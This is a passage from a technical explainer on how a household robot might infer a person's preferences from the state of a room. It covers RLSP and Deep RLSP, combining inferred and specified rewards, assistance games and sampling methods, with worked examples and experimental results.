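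The same survey reports a proof that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant. The proof is about recordings of behavior, but the example of the battery that Alice could also have thrown away shows that the same principle applies to a single state. A robot might learn more from seeing how she left both her home and her office than from a second look at her home, though nobody has tested this for single states.

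### Alice herself

RLSP assumes that one person with fixed preferences produced the observed state, but most homes have several occupants. If one of them piles the post on the table and another clears it away, the state of the table mainly reflects who was last in the room, and the robot would wrongly attribute it to the preferences of a single person, Alice. Shah lists this among the reasons why nobody could currently run RLSP in the real world, along with the fact that people's values change and that others can manipulate them. For example, a stair gate may remain for years after the child has grown up, and the robot would take it as evidence that Alice still wants it there.

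People also change in how well they know their own preferences. Alice may be trying the sofa in one corner this week and another corner next week. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches such a person, called the learner, and tries to infer her reward. They measure how well she is doing by her *regret*. In the simplest setting, with a single repeated choice, this is the difference between what the best action would have earned over $n$ steps and what her own actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ earned:

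$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} R(a_t)$$

A *no-regret* learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn what is best for such a person by guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last. The total loss from acting on these guesses is at most her regret plus one. But the observer can't learn the sizes of her rewards, because for any prediction method there is some no-regret learner for whom the error never shrinks on average. For example, someone who soon settles on thrillers shows that she likes them best, but not whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

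The results are better for a learner who makes Boltzmann choices and whose reward estimates converge to the truth. An observer who knows how noisy her choices are can infer the rewards, up to a constant, from how often she takes each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that some method is also guaranteed to predict her choice probabilities.

The impossibility result also applies to a robot that sees only one state, because an observer with the full record could have ignored all but the last state. The positive results depend on counting choices over time, so they don't apply to this robot. The robot also can't tell from one state that Alice broke the vase in her first week, before she knew that the shelf wobbled.

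Boltzmann-rationality doesn't help here because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, it represents only an inability to choose the best action reliably, not learning or exploration. It also uses the same level of noise everywhere, although Alice may be clumsier on the stairs than in the kitchen. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, argues for letting the level vary with the state, but did not complete the experiments to test this.

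Economists derive the same formula for choices in another way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that in their models, a person always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because she has reasons that the observer can't see. To keep the calculations manageable, the models usually assume that these hidden reasons are independent from one step to the next. Suppose Alice takes the long way round the room for a month because a bad knee keeps her off the step beside the vase. Her hidden reason is the same every day, but the robot treats each crossing as new evidence that she cares about the vase.

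Alice's beliefs raise the same difficulty. RLSP assumes that they match the real probabilities, since the simulated Alice plans with the robot's dynamics. The survey calls this a strong assumption. If Alice wrongly thinks the floorboards by the vase are rotten, she will walk round them and leave the vase intact. Researchers can sometimes recover beliefs when they already know the reward. The survey's example is professional tennis, where a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, so the choice of serve can show what the server expects to happen. But Alice's reward is unknown, so the robot can't tell from the intact vase alone whether she wanted to keep it or was mistaken about the floor.

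### Preferences that nobody acted on

All of these cases assume that somebody has been acting on her preferences in the place where the robot starts. Shah said he did not run RLSP on the test worlds that Krakovna and colleagues had built for relative reachability because no human had acted in them, so RLSP would very probably have failed.

People's surroundings also suit them in ways that nobody brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which we want in the atmosphere and which is there in spite of what people do. RLSP infers preferences from signs of human effort, and there are none here, so it would not infer this one. Shah adds that evolution fitted people to their environment, which is why they like so much that they never arranged. He thinks RLSP might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air, presumably because human activity has been adding it.

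In his dissertation, Shah argues that a final state is particularly suited to showing what should *not* be changed. The composition of the air is as clear an example as a vase, but the method misses it because nobody had to do anything to preserve it. Shah and colleagues think this gap matters little for household robots, which can't do much to the atmosphere, but expect it to matter more for more capable AI systems.

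## How should the inferred reward be combined with the robot's instructions?

People use household robots for chores, which Shah and Krasheninnikov describe as ways in which we want our house to be different from how it is now. But the inferred reward has a status quo bias. The observed state usually scores near the top, so most changes lower the score.

The inferred reward can conflict with the robot's instructions, as in the case of a messy room. Suppose Alice has one chance to clear up a mess and doesn't take it. With a unit-variance prior, the robot infers that she likes the mess, with a weight of +0.40. The calculation is the same as for the vase, with the sign reversed. If she passes up three chances, and a cleared room would have stayed clear, the weight is +0.92. She then tells the robot to tidy up, which the designer writes as a weight of −1 on mess.

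The inferred reward can also include a task, as it did with the apples. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should learn tasks from the observed state, because it may do the inferred task instead of the one Alice sets.

### Adding the rewards

In the gridworld tests, the robot planned with $\theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$. For the mess that Alice ignored three times, the combined weight is $0.92 - \lambda$, so the robot tidies it only if $\lambda$ is above 0.92. In the ten-step room, an inferred weight of −0.92 on broken vases protects the vase only if $\lambda$ is below 3.68. A designer who wants a tidy room and an unbroken vase can therefore pick any $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 3.68.

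But the limit was 0.04 for the vase that Alice never passed, so no value of $\lambda$ both gets the room tidied and keeps that vase whole. The designer would like the robot to rely on the instructions about mess and ignore their omission of vases, but $\lambda$ scales every weight in the instructions by the same factor.

### Centring the prior on the instructions

RLSP already uses a Gaussian prior centred at zero. Shah and colleagues also tried centring it on the specified reward, so that the robot maximises

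$$\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) - \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{spec}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and uses the result directly as its final reward. The standard deviation $\sigma$ takes over the job of $\lambda$, since a small $\sigma$ keeps the robot close to its instructions.

Shah and colleagues explain why it isn't a proper use of Bayes' rule for the robot to start from what Alice asked for and revise it after seeing the room. The prior should describe what Alice's reward probably is before the robot looks at the room, so using her instructions as the prior assumes that her reward probably resembles them. But she gives instructions because she wants to change a room that she has already arranged to suit herself, so the reward behind her past behaviour will predictably differ from the instructions. For example, someone who sends a robot to the purple door may never go there herself. The designer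 can't just drop the false assumption, because without it the final reward would give the robot no reason to do its task.

The two methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Setting the slope of the expression above to zero, and doing the same for the zero-centred prior with $\lambda = 1$, gives

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{spec}} + \sigma^2\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

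in both cases. The additive method computes the gradient at $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$, the weights inferred without the instructions, and the prior-centred method computes it at $\theta_{\text{final}}$. If the specified reward is zero, as in the apple world, the two coincide.

They can still disagree about the mess. With a unit-variance prior and an instruction of −1:

| Chances Alice had to tidy | Additive method | Prior centred on the instructions |
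|---|---|---|
| One | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Three | −0.08 | +0.49 |

If Alice disliked mess as much as the instructions imply, she would probably not have left it three times, so the prior-centred method makes a large correction. The robot then leaves the mess alone despite being told to clear it. With the additive method, the robot still tidies, but the reward for tidying is only just high enough.

### How the two methods compared

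Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the room with the vase, the toy train world and the battery world. They measured how the robot's true reward changed with the balance between the two rewards. To put both methods on the same scale, they fixed $\lambda$ at 1 in the additive method and varied $\sigma$ in both. A larger $\sigma$ lets the inferred weights grow, which has much the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$.

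With ordinary planning, the robot's behaviour changes abruptly at certain values of $\sigma$, and the two methods often led to identical behaviour. The robot therefore also planned with soft value iteration at two noise levels, which makes the changes more gradual. The methods performed very similarly overall, with some evidence that the additive one was slightly more robust to the choice of $\sigma$. That would help in a real house, where designers have no true reward to tune $\sigma$ against.

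The instructions in these three worlds concerned only a door or a running train. None required the robot to undo something Alice had left in place, so the comparison doesn't cover the case where the formulas differ most.

The additive method also lets the two rewards use different features, so a designer could add a reward based on the number of dishes served to an inferred reward based on vases and carpets.

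### What a sum conceals

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when two inferred rewards conflict, at least one of them probably rests on a wrong assumption. They think the robot should then become less certain about what Alice wants. In one of their examples, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she usually chose cheaper ones. Her words give weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past choices give the reverse. The scores work out as follows:

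| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her past choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

If the assistant adds the rewards, it books the five-hour flight, which neither reward ranks first. That may suit Alice, but the sum is a single reward that doesn't show the two disagreed, so the assistant has no reason to check with her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant keep some probability on rewards that favour each of the four flights, and ask her.

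Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a distribution of rewards. To draw each reward, it simulates a set of recordings in which a random proportion follow one of the two original rewards and the rest follow the other. It then runs ordinary IRL on the recordings to find a single reward that explains them all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that a robot following any reward from this distribution can expect at least as much true reward as it would get from following the worse of the two originals. This is a modest guarantee, because both originals may be bad.

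Seven ways of combining rewards have been tested in a small kitchen gridworld, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. In one test, the robot found a cake in the kitchen and used RLSP to infer a weight of about 0.1 on cakes. Its instructions also favoured cake. With six of the methods, it baked another. The seventh gave a Gaussian distribution over the weight on cakes, with a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a probability of more than one in five that Alice dislikes cake. With this method, the robot didn't bake, to keep its options open.

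In another test, one reward favoured toast and the other favoured cake, but less strongly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted the robot to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. With the additive method, it always made toast. With MIRD and a variant of it, the robot made toast least often, but it sometimes did nothing. Both rewards in this test were handwritten, so the experiments don't show how any method handles a conflict between instructions and a reward that RLSP inferred.

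### Alice's errands and her house rules

Much of the conflict between the inferred reward and the robot's instructions comes from parts of the inferred reward that the robot doesn't need. If Alice walked to the black door without breaking the vase, RLSP may infer that she likes the black door and dislikes broken vases. The robot needs to know that she dislikes broken vases, but it doesn't need to know about the door, which was only where she was going that day.

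Shah and colleagues suggest splitting $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ into a task reward, which covers what Alice was doing, and a *frame* reward, which covers the conditions she kept fixed while doing it. The robot would then plan with $\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$. The name comes from the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes.

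A single state gives little help in separating the task reward from the frame reward, because the door and the vase are both part of what Alice left behind. Shah and Krasheninnikov propose learning the frame reward from several people who have different tasks but the same frame, or from one person whose tasks change over time. They also mention modelling the frame as a set of constraints and learning those separately.

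An invented example shows why observing several people would help. Each person passes a vase once, carefully or carelessly, and then leaves by either the black door or the green door. From one person who left the vase whole and used the black door, the robot estimates reward weights of −0.40 for broken vases, +0.34 for the black door and −0.34 for the green one. If a second person also leaves the vase whole but uses the green door, and the robot fits a single set of weights to both rooms, the door weights become 0 and the weight on broken vases drops to about −0.67. If both people had used the black door because they had the same errand, the robot would have wrongly inferred that people should use that door in general.

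Nobody has tested this on single states, but Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment with recordings in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They assumed that an expert's reward is the sum of a known task reward and an unknown "common-sense" reward shared by all tasks. They used a simulated robot arm with tasks such as closing a drawer, and in one experiment the common-sense reward was for moving the arm at a set speed. They inferred this reward from the recordings, then checked whether a new agent trained on it moved at the right speed.

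The reward inferred from a single task had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and the new agent didn't learn the right speed even on that task. A reward inferred from several versions of one task, with the target in different places, worked for new targets but not for other tasks. When Glazer and colleagues used several different tasks, the correlation on an unseen task rose to 0.88. The new agent's average speed on that task was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone.

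These results support looking at people with varied tasks. But the experiment used 10,000 recordings per expert, and the researchers supplied each expert's task reward. A robot in Alice's room sees only one state and must also guess her errand.

### Asking Alice

Shah and Krasheninnikov call adding the rewards a "simple heuristic" that they used to demonstrate the algorithm. They write that the robot would ideally notice where the two rewards conflict and ask Alice how to proceed.

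The robot needs the full posterior distribution to decide which conflicts with its instructions to ask Alice about. Single estimates of +0.92 for mess and 0 for dust that Alice couldn't control both differ from an instruction of −1, but only the estimate for mess rests on evidence and is worth asking about. Shah and colleagues suggest using the posterior to find features where the robot is confident in an inference that conflicts with the specified reward, and asking Alice about them. In their experiments, they used only the average of the distribution.

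The robot can't ask about everything before it starts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark that we would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how we want our walls painted before it would bake a cake. They suggest that the robot start its plan and pause only when the next action would rule out something Alice might want, as with the dough in their kitchen tests.

### A better prior from the instructions

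The prior-centred method also misreads what the instructions leave out. If the designer never mentions vases, the specified weight on broken vases is 0, and the prior treats that 0 as a sign that Alice probably doesn't mind. *Inverse reward design* offers a more careful reading. As Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe it, designers usually adjust a reward until the robot behaves well in the environments where they test it. The written reward $\tilde\theta$ is therefore evidence about the true reward $\theta^*$:

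$$p(\tilde\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp\big(\theta^{*\top} \mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{\tilde\theta}$ is the list of feature counts the robot produces in the test environment when it follows $\tilde\theta$. If that environment had no vases, the count of broken vases is 0 for every written reward, so the weight on broken vases drops out. The robot then can't infer anything about vases from the designer's failure to mention them, but it can learn about them from Alice's room.

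A reader of Shah's post about RLSP asked whether the method could be combined with inverse reward design in a principled way. Shah agreed that the two seemed to fit together. He suggested using inverse reward design during training to get a distribution over rewards, then using that distribution as the prior for RLSP. He thought the robot might even be able to maximise the resulting reward directly, without the cautious planning that inverse reward design normally needs.

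He also explained why this is hard to test. Inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, and no human had been acting in the existing ones. RLSP therefore can't be used in them, just as it couldn't be used in the environments built for relative reachability.

Even this prior would not explain why Alice left a mess she now wants cleared, because it corrects only how the robot interprets her instructions.

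### A reward that only Alice knows

In his dissertation, Shah reframes the problem so that the robot has no fixed reward of its own and instead tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. It learns from the state of the world because doing so helps it act well. What it learns becomes a prior belief, which it updates as it interacts with the human.

This is a form of what other researchers call an *assistance game*. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues define the term in *AssistanceZero* (2025) as a game in which a user and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that the assistant is uncertain about at first.

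Suppose the robot in the ten-step room knows that being at the purple door is worth 1 point per step, and the vase has survived three steps with Alice. As in the earlier example, it assigns probability 0.80 to a weight of −1 on broken vases, 0.18 to a weight of 0 and 0.015 to a weight of +1. The detour earns 4 points, and the direct path earns about −0.3 on average. If the robot could ask Alice first and then choose the better path, it would earn about 4.5 on average. It should therefore ask if doing so reduces its reward by less than half a point, and otherwise take the detour.

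If the vase had survived only one step, the robot would be much less sure, and the answer would be worth about 2.5 points. A robot that adds two fixed rewards never makes this comparison because it doesn't measure how much it might learn from her.

Alice's reactions also count as evidence. Suppose she would object nine times in ten if she minded, but she sees the robot heading for the vase and says nothing. The robot's estimate of the probability that she minds then falls from 0.80 to 0.29. The observed state gives the robot a reason to be careful at the start, but it doesn't commit it to keeping the room as it is.

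This formulation has no $\lambda$, but it still requires a model of how Alice's instructions and silences depend on what she wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that if such a model is wrong, two sources can contradict each other so badly that every reward looks improbable, and the posterior is then likely to be meaningless. This could happen if Alice was too busy to tidy but the robot assumes she always had time.

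The calculations also become much harder outside small examples. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, because scaling them up requires both an accurate model of the user and good decisions under uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players play repeatedly. In their setting, the human sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. The robot in Alice's room instead sees the state of the world and none of the actions that led to it.

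## Can past trajectories and rewards be sampled instead of enumerated?

RLSP goes through every state of the world to find the single best set of reward weights. A robot could instead randomly sample many plausible sets, which would show how unsure it should be. It could also sample some of Alice's possible pasts rather than adding up all of them, which might let it work in worlds with too many states to list.

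### Drawing sets of weights

The earlier posteriors covered only three listed weights, and no list could cover every possible set. Shah and colleagues therefore also describe an algorithm based on *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a standard method that wanders through the possible weights and spends time in each region in proportion to its probability:

1. Draw a first $\theta$ from the prior, run soft value iteration to get Alice's policy, and compute $p = p(s_0 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$.
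2. Propose new weights $\theta'$ by adding a small random change to each weight.
3. Run soft value iteration for $\theta'$, starting from the old values to save time, and compute $p'$ in the same way.
4. Move to $\theta'$ if $p'$ is larger than $p$. Otherwise move with probability $p'/p$ and stay put the rest of the time.
5. Add the current weights to the list of samples and go back to step 2.

For the vase that is whole after one step, with a unit-variance prior, suppose the robot's current weight is −0.40 and it proposes −1.40. The likelihood rises from 0.599 to 0.802, but the prior falls from 0.923 to 0.375 (leaving out a factor common to both). The ratio $p'/p$ is about 0.54, so the robot accepts the move with that probability. It never needs the total probability over all possible weights, because that total cancels in the ratio.

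The samples can show things that the single best estimate hides. These figures are for the invented vase and dust examples, with the same prior:

| Evidence | Best single weight | Probability that the weight is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Vase whole after one step | −0.40 | 0.32 |
| Vase whole after three steps | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| Dust that Alice could not affect | 0 | 0.50 |

The robot should think there is nearly a one-in-three chance that Alice likes broken vases, even though a weight of −0.40 suggests she mildly dislikes them.

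Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the full distribution to act cautiously or to identify the features it is unsure about. This might have helped with the vase that the robot broke, which Alice never passed. The full posterior for that vase's weight would be almost as wide as the prior, with a standard deviation of nearly 1. A robot that planned for a weight one standard deviation below the average would take the detour in the ten-step room. But it would be just as cautious about dust, carpets and everything else it knew nothing about, and might end up doing very little.

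The authors did not pursue the sampler further because it was slower and noisier than gradient-based RLSP in their first experiments, though they give no figures for the difference. One likely reason is that the gradient shows which way to adjust the reward estimate, while the sampler guesses, and a rejected guess takes as much computation as an accepted one. Averaging the samples also discarded the information that was the main reason for sampling.

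Speed aside, the sampler still computes the likelihood exactly, so it has to list the states, just as RLSP does.

### Simulating forwards and counting hits

To avoid listing states, the robot has to estimate the likelihood itself. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, whose problem of learning from summaries includes the one-state problem, do this by simulation. For a given reward, the robot simulates Alice $N$ times and averages the probability that each simulated path would produce the observed summary. When the summary is the last state, that probability is 1 if the run ends in $s_0$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the estimate is just the share of hits:

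$$\hat p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{\text{number of runs that end in } s_0}{N}$$

Statisticians call this *rejection sampling* because the robot throws away every run that doesn't match. It needs a simulator of the world but no table of transition probabilities, and it can handle infinitely many states.

A simulated run counts only if everything in the room matches, including where Alice is standing. Suppose she would leave the room exactly as the robot finds it once in 10,000 visits. A thousand runs will then contain no match about 90% of the time. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant such as $1/N$ to keep the estimate above zero. With no matches, that gives 0.001, which is ten times too high. It also gives 0.001 for a reward under which Alice could never have left the room this way. To get the estimate right to within about 10%, the robot would need around a million runs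 for each reward it tries.

Their other method, *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), also counts near misses. The robot measures how far each simulated summary is from the real one and estimates the probability that the distance falls below a threshold. This suits a summary such as the length of a walk, where 19 minutes is obviously close to 20, but it is harder to apply to a room. If one simulated room differs from the real one only in a broken vase, and another only in the angle of a chair, somebody has to decide which is closer to the real one, and that is nearly the same as asking what Alice cares about.

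Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested the methods on simulated walkers who cross a grid from the edge to the centre. The observer sees only where each walker started and how many steps the walk took, and must infer how much the walkers dislike two or three kinds of terrain. With 1,000 simulated paths per estimate, both methods recovered the weights about as accurately as the exact sum, and they kept working on grids where the exact sum took too long. In one case the likelihood constrained the weights' relative sizes well but left their overall size uncertain, which a single estimate would not have revealed. But these tests used many walks by the same kind of walker (200 in the test of running time), whereas Alice's robot has only one room to learn from.

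They also applied ABC to real data from a study of computer users who searched for an item in a drop-down menu. Using only the search times as the summary, they estimated that users looked at each item for about 260 milliseconds. The fitted model's average search times were close to the real ones, at 980 milliseconds against the real 970 when the item was in the menu, and 430 against 470 when it was not.

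The model matched users' eye movements less well. When the item was present, the model made 3.1 eye movements per search and users made 2.2. When it was absent, the model made 1.4 and users made 1.9. A model can therefore reproduce a summary well while being wrong about the behavior that produced it. Similarly, a robot could infer actions that would produce the room it observes but that Alice never took.

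### What people infer from cookie crumbs

People seem to make this kind of inference without a million simulations. To test how well they do it, Lopez-Brau and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of a room laid out as a seven-by-seven grid, with up to three doors and a goal in each of three corners. Someone had dropped a small pile of cookie crumbs on one square, and the volunteers had to judge which door that person had used and which corner they were heading for.

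The researchers' model is close to the one for Alice. It assumes that people move towards a goal efficiently, with a little noise, and that they are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the way. The probability of the scene $s$, given a door $d$ and a goal $g$, is

$$p(s \mid d, g) = \sum_{\tau} p(s \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid d, g)$$

where $p(s \mid \tau)$ is 1 divided by the length of the path $\tau$ if the path crosses the crumbs, and 0 otherwise. The model estimates this by rejection sampling, with 1,000 draws of a door and a goal and 1,000 paths for each draw. That makes a million paths per room, or about 333,000 for each goal.

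| Experiment | Volunteers | Task | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 40 | Judge door and goal in 23 rooms | 0.94 |
| 1b | 160 | The same, after seeing the person's nine earlier visits | 0.91 |
| 3 | 40 | Judge from two piles of crumbs whether one or two people had been there | 0.76 |

The volunteers were unsure about the same rooms as the model was. The researchers also tried to predict the volunteers' answers from simple cues, such as how close the crumbs were to each door and corner. This cue-based model reached a correlation of only 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.19 in the last, even though it was fitted to those answers.

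In another experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which supports the idea that people judge goals by reconstructing movements. On average, the model gave a drawn path nearly 17,000 times the probability that a random walker did. The random walker is a weak baseline, though, because it avoided only stepping straight back where it came from, and few people would expect a stranger to cross a room that way. The volunteers' paths were also more roundabout than the model's.

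The last experiment is relevant to a weakness of RLSP, which treats the traces left by a whole household as one person's. The crumb model compares how well one path and two paths explain the scene. People's answers differed more from the model's in this experiment than in the earlier ones, especially when the evidence only slightly favored one answer.

The instructions told the volunteers that somebody had been in the room, and that this person was equally likely to use any door and had gone directly to one of the three corners. The model makes the same assumptions. The experiments show that people can reason much as the model does once they know the rules, but they are weaker evidence of how people interpret a real kitchen. Lopez-Brau and colleagues list the simple scenes and the narrow range of goals as limitations, and they don't claim that people run simulations in their heads.

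In a related study, *Whodunnit?*, volunteers judged which of two people had done something in a household from visual evidence, sound, or both. They did best with both, and a simulation model again reproduced the pattern of their answers. A robot that observes only a single state of a room doesn't have the sound evidence.

People can also leave misleading traces on purpose. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues set up a game in which people steal each other's snacks and others try to identify the thief. The suspects changed their behavior when they wanted to deceive. Alice has no reason to trick her robot, but if she knows it will learn from the state of her room, she may tidy up for its benefit before switching it on. RLSP's model of her does not include that motive.

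### Working backwards from the snapshot

In the crumb model, most simulated paths never touch the crumbs, so simulating them is wasted work. Chandra, Chen and colleagues avoid this in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* by borrowing a technique from computer graphics. To draw a scene, a graphics program adds up the light travelling from the lamps to the camera. Most rays leaving a lamp miss the camera, so programs follow rays backwards from the camera until they reach a lamp. Chandra and colleagues likewise start from the state in the snapshot and extend the person's path into the past.

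In their problem, somebody is on the way to an unknown goal $g$, and the observer sees them once, in state $x$, possibly in the middle of the journey. To estimate how probable the snapshot is for one goal, the algorithm does the following:

1. Simulate the person forwards from $x$ until they reach $g$.
2. Toss a weighted coin that ends the past here with probability $1/d$, where $d$ is roughly how many states back a path should go.
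3. If the past continues, pick a previous state at random, favouring those from which someone heading for $g$ would probably have moved into the current one. Multiply a running weight $w$, which starts at 1, by the probability of that move and divide it by the probability of having picked it. Divide by $1 - 1/d$ as well, and return to step 2.
4. When the past ends, in some state $s$, record the estimate

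$$\hat p(x \mid g) = \frac{d \cdot p(s) \cdot w}{n}$$

where $p(s)$ is the prior probability of starting in $s$ and $n$ is the number of states on the whole path. Dividing by $n$ makes the same assumption as the crumb model, that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any moment of the journey. The final answer for each goal is the average of several such estimates.

The weight keeps the average correct however the algorithm picks the previous state. Suppose two squares lead into $x$, and someone heading for $g$ would step into $x$ with probability 0.9 from the left and 0.1 from the right. If the algorithm picks each square half the time, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1. If it picks the left square 69% of the time, the weights are 1.30 and 0.32, and their average, allowing for how often each occurs, is again 1. The second choice gives less scattered estimates, so fewer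 are needed. Similarly, the coin ends many paths early, and the factors of $d$ and $1 - 1/d$ make up for the ones it cuts off.

Backward paths can have the opposite problem and never reach a plausible starting point. If the observer knows only that a commuter set out from some red house in the city, most paths traced back from the office will end at houses of other colours. The algorithm can therefore also simulate some journeys forwards from red houses and store the states they pass through. When a backward path reaches a stored state, it joins that journey. Graphics researchers call this *bidirectional path tracing*.

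Chandra and colleagues checked the method against rejection sampling on a four-by-four grid. With 25,000 samples each, the two gave indistinguishable likelihoods in every square.

### How much it saves

The comparison of the two methods used three kinds of puzzle. The first was the seven-by-seven room, with gems in place of the corners. In the second, the person had to fetch the right key to open a door in front of a gem. In the third, someone was spelling a word with six lettered blocks when an interruption, such as a fire alarm, made them leave. The observer had to guess the word and which blocks the person had touched.

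Their headline figure is a saving of up to 30,000 times, because their method used 10 samples per goal where Lopez-Brau and colleagues had used over 300,000. This compares numbers of samples and not accuracy. They also ran both methods with 10 samples and measured the share of probability that each placed on the wrong goals, treating their own method's answer after 1,000 samples as the truth:

| Puzzle | Rejection sampling | Backward sampling |
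|---|---|---|
| Gems, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Gems, starting anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, none picked up yet | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Word blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

At equal numbers of samples, the new method's errors are about a third of the old one's, which is a solid improvement but far from 30,000-fold. In the simplest room, even rejection sampling gets close with 10 samples, so this puzzle needed far fewer than the 300,000 paths used in the crumb study. But in the word puzzles, rejection sampling sometimes found no matching path in 1,000 tries. The new method always found matching paths, but with 10 samples it misplaced more than a third of the probability.

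The researchers recruited 200 people for each kind of puzzle and found that the participants' judgements correlated strongly with the method's. The key and block puzzles extend the crumb results to problems with several stages, and to one that doesn't involve moving through space.

Further examples, without human comparisons, show the range of problems the method can handle. In one, it infers which of two figures in a museum is the thief, which is the guard and which door is the exit. In another, it infers from a still picture how fast a cart and the pole balanced on it are moving. Rejection sampling can't solve the second problem because positions and speeds can take any value, so a random run has zero chance of passing through exactly the observed state. Simulating backwards is possible, but the physics is hard to reverse, so Chandra and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate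 the reversal.

### One goal or many weights

Lopez-Brau's and Chandra's methods solve a narrower problem than RLSP does. They assume the person wants one item from a known list, such as the red gem, and return a probability for each item. Both methods fix the noise level and step penalty in advance. In RLSP, Alice has a weight for every feature and trades the features off against each other. A robot that knows only that Alice was going to the black door with probability 0.8 can't tell how long a detour she would make to avoid breaking a vase.

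We could turn preferences into goals by listing combinations, such as "reach the black door and keep the vase whole", but the list grows quickly. Ten features that Alice might like, dislike or ignore give 59,049 combinations, even without accounting for how strongly she feels about each. Chandra and colleagues try every goal in turn, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of goals.

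In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), an observer uses the evidence and learned patterns of what usually goes together to think of possible goals, then checks only those instead of every possible goal. Nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, but once someone has stacked an *n* on a *g*, an observer can quickly think of words that end that way. Similarly, someone who has boiled a kettle may be about to make tea. Beller, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal inference through mental simulation*, found that a model that simulates mainly from promising hypotheses matched people's judgements about past events as well as their eye movements. A robot would need similar patterns for households, and it would overlook any preference they don't suggest.

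Chandra and colleagues answer a narrower question, but they drop two awkward assumptions. Their method averages over pasts of every length, so it doesn't require choosing a past horizon $T$. They call RLSP highly sensitive to that choice, and the earlier apple calculations support this. Their method also allows for a person who is still on the way somewhere when the observer arrives. This would help with Alice's moving boxes, but only if "moving house" were on the robot's list of goals.

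The two kinds of sampling can also work together. Chandra and colleagues note that an MCMC sampler still converges to the right distribution if its random estimates of the likelihood are correct on average. They suggest using this to sample goals. By the same reasoning, the robot could sample weights, using estimates from backward paths instead of the exact likelihood in steps 1 and 3 of the algorithm that Shah and colleagues abandoned. Rejection sampling with $1/N$ added would not work here, because the added constant makes the estimates too high on average.

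Two obstacles remain. First, the robot needs Alice's policy for every set of weights it tries. Chandra and colleagues plan only from the states that come up instead of computing the policy for the whole world, but their planner assumes a single goal to reach. Second, the backward step needs a list of the states that could have come before the current one. This list is short on a grid, where each square has only a few neighbours, but the joints of a simulated robot could have been in any of infinitely many positions a moment earlier. For that case, Lindner and colleagues train models to guess the previous state.

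## How does Deep RLSP simulate the past when states cannot be listed?

Lindner and colleagues built their 2021 algorithm, Deep RLSP, for simulated robots such as the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner whose state is a list of joint positions and velocities. In their opening example, the algorithm receives one state, in which the half-cheetah is balancing on its front leg, and must infer how the robot got there. A trained controller produced this behaviour, so it takes Alice's place.

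Exact RLSP keeps a table entry for every state, which is impossible for the half-cheetah because it has infinitely many states. Deep RLSP uses samples instead. It simulates Alice's past backwards from the observed state, then simulates her forwards from the point where that past began. It adjusts the reward to make the two simulations more alike.

### Stepping backwards

The exact gradient averages the ordinary IRL gradient over every possible past, weighted by the probability of that past given $s_0$. If the robot could draw pasts at random with those probabilities, it could estimate the average from a few hundred of them. Lindner and colleagues show that it can draw them one step at a time, because the probability splits into a product:

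$$p(s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \dots, s_{-1}, a_{-1} \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

These factors don't depend on later states and actions because of the Markov property. Once the robot knows that Alice was in $s_{t+1}$, it can learn nothing more about how she got there from what she did afterwards.

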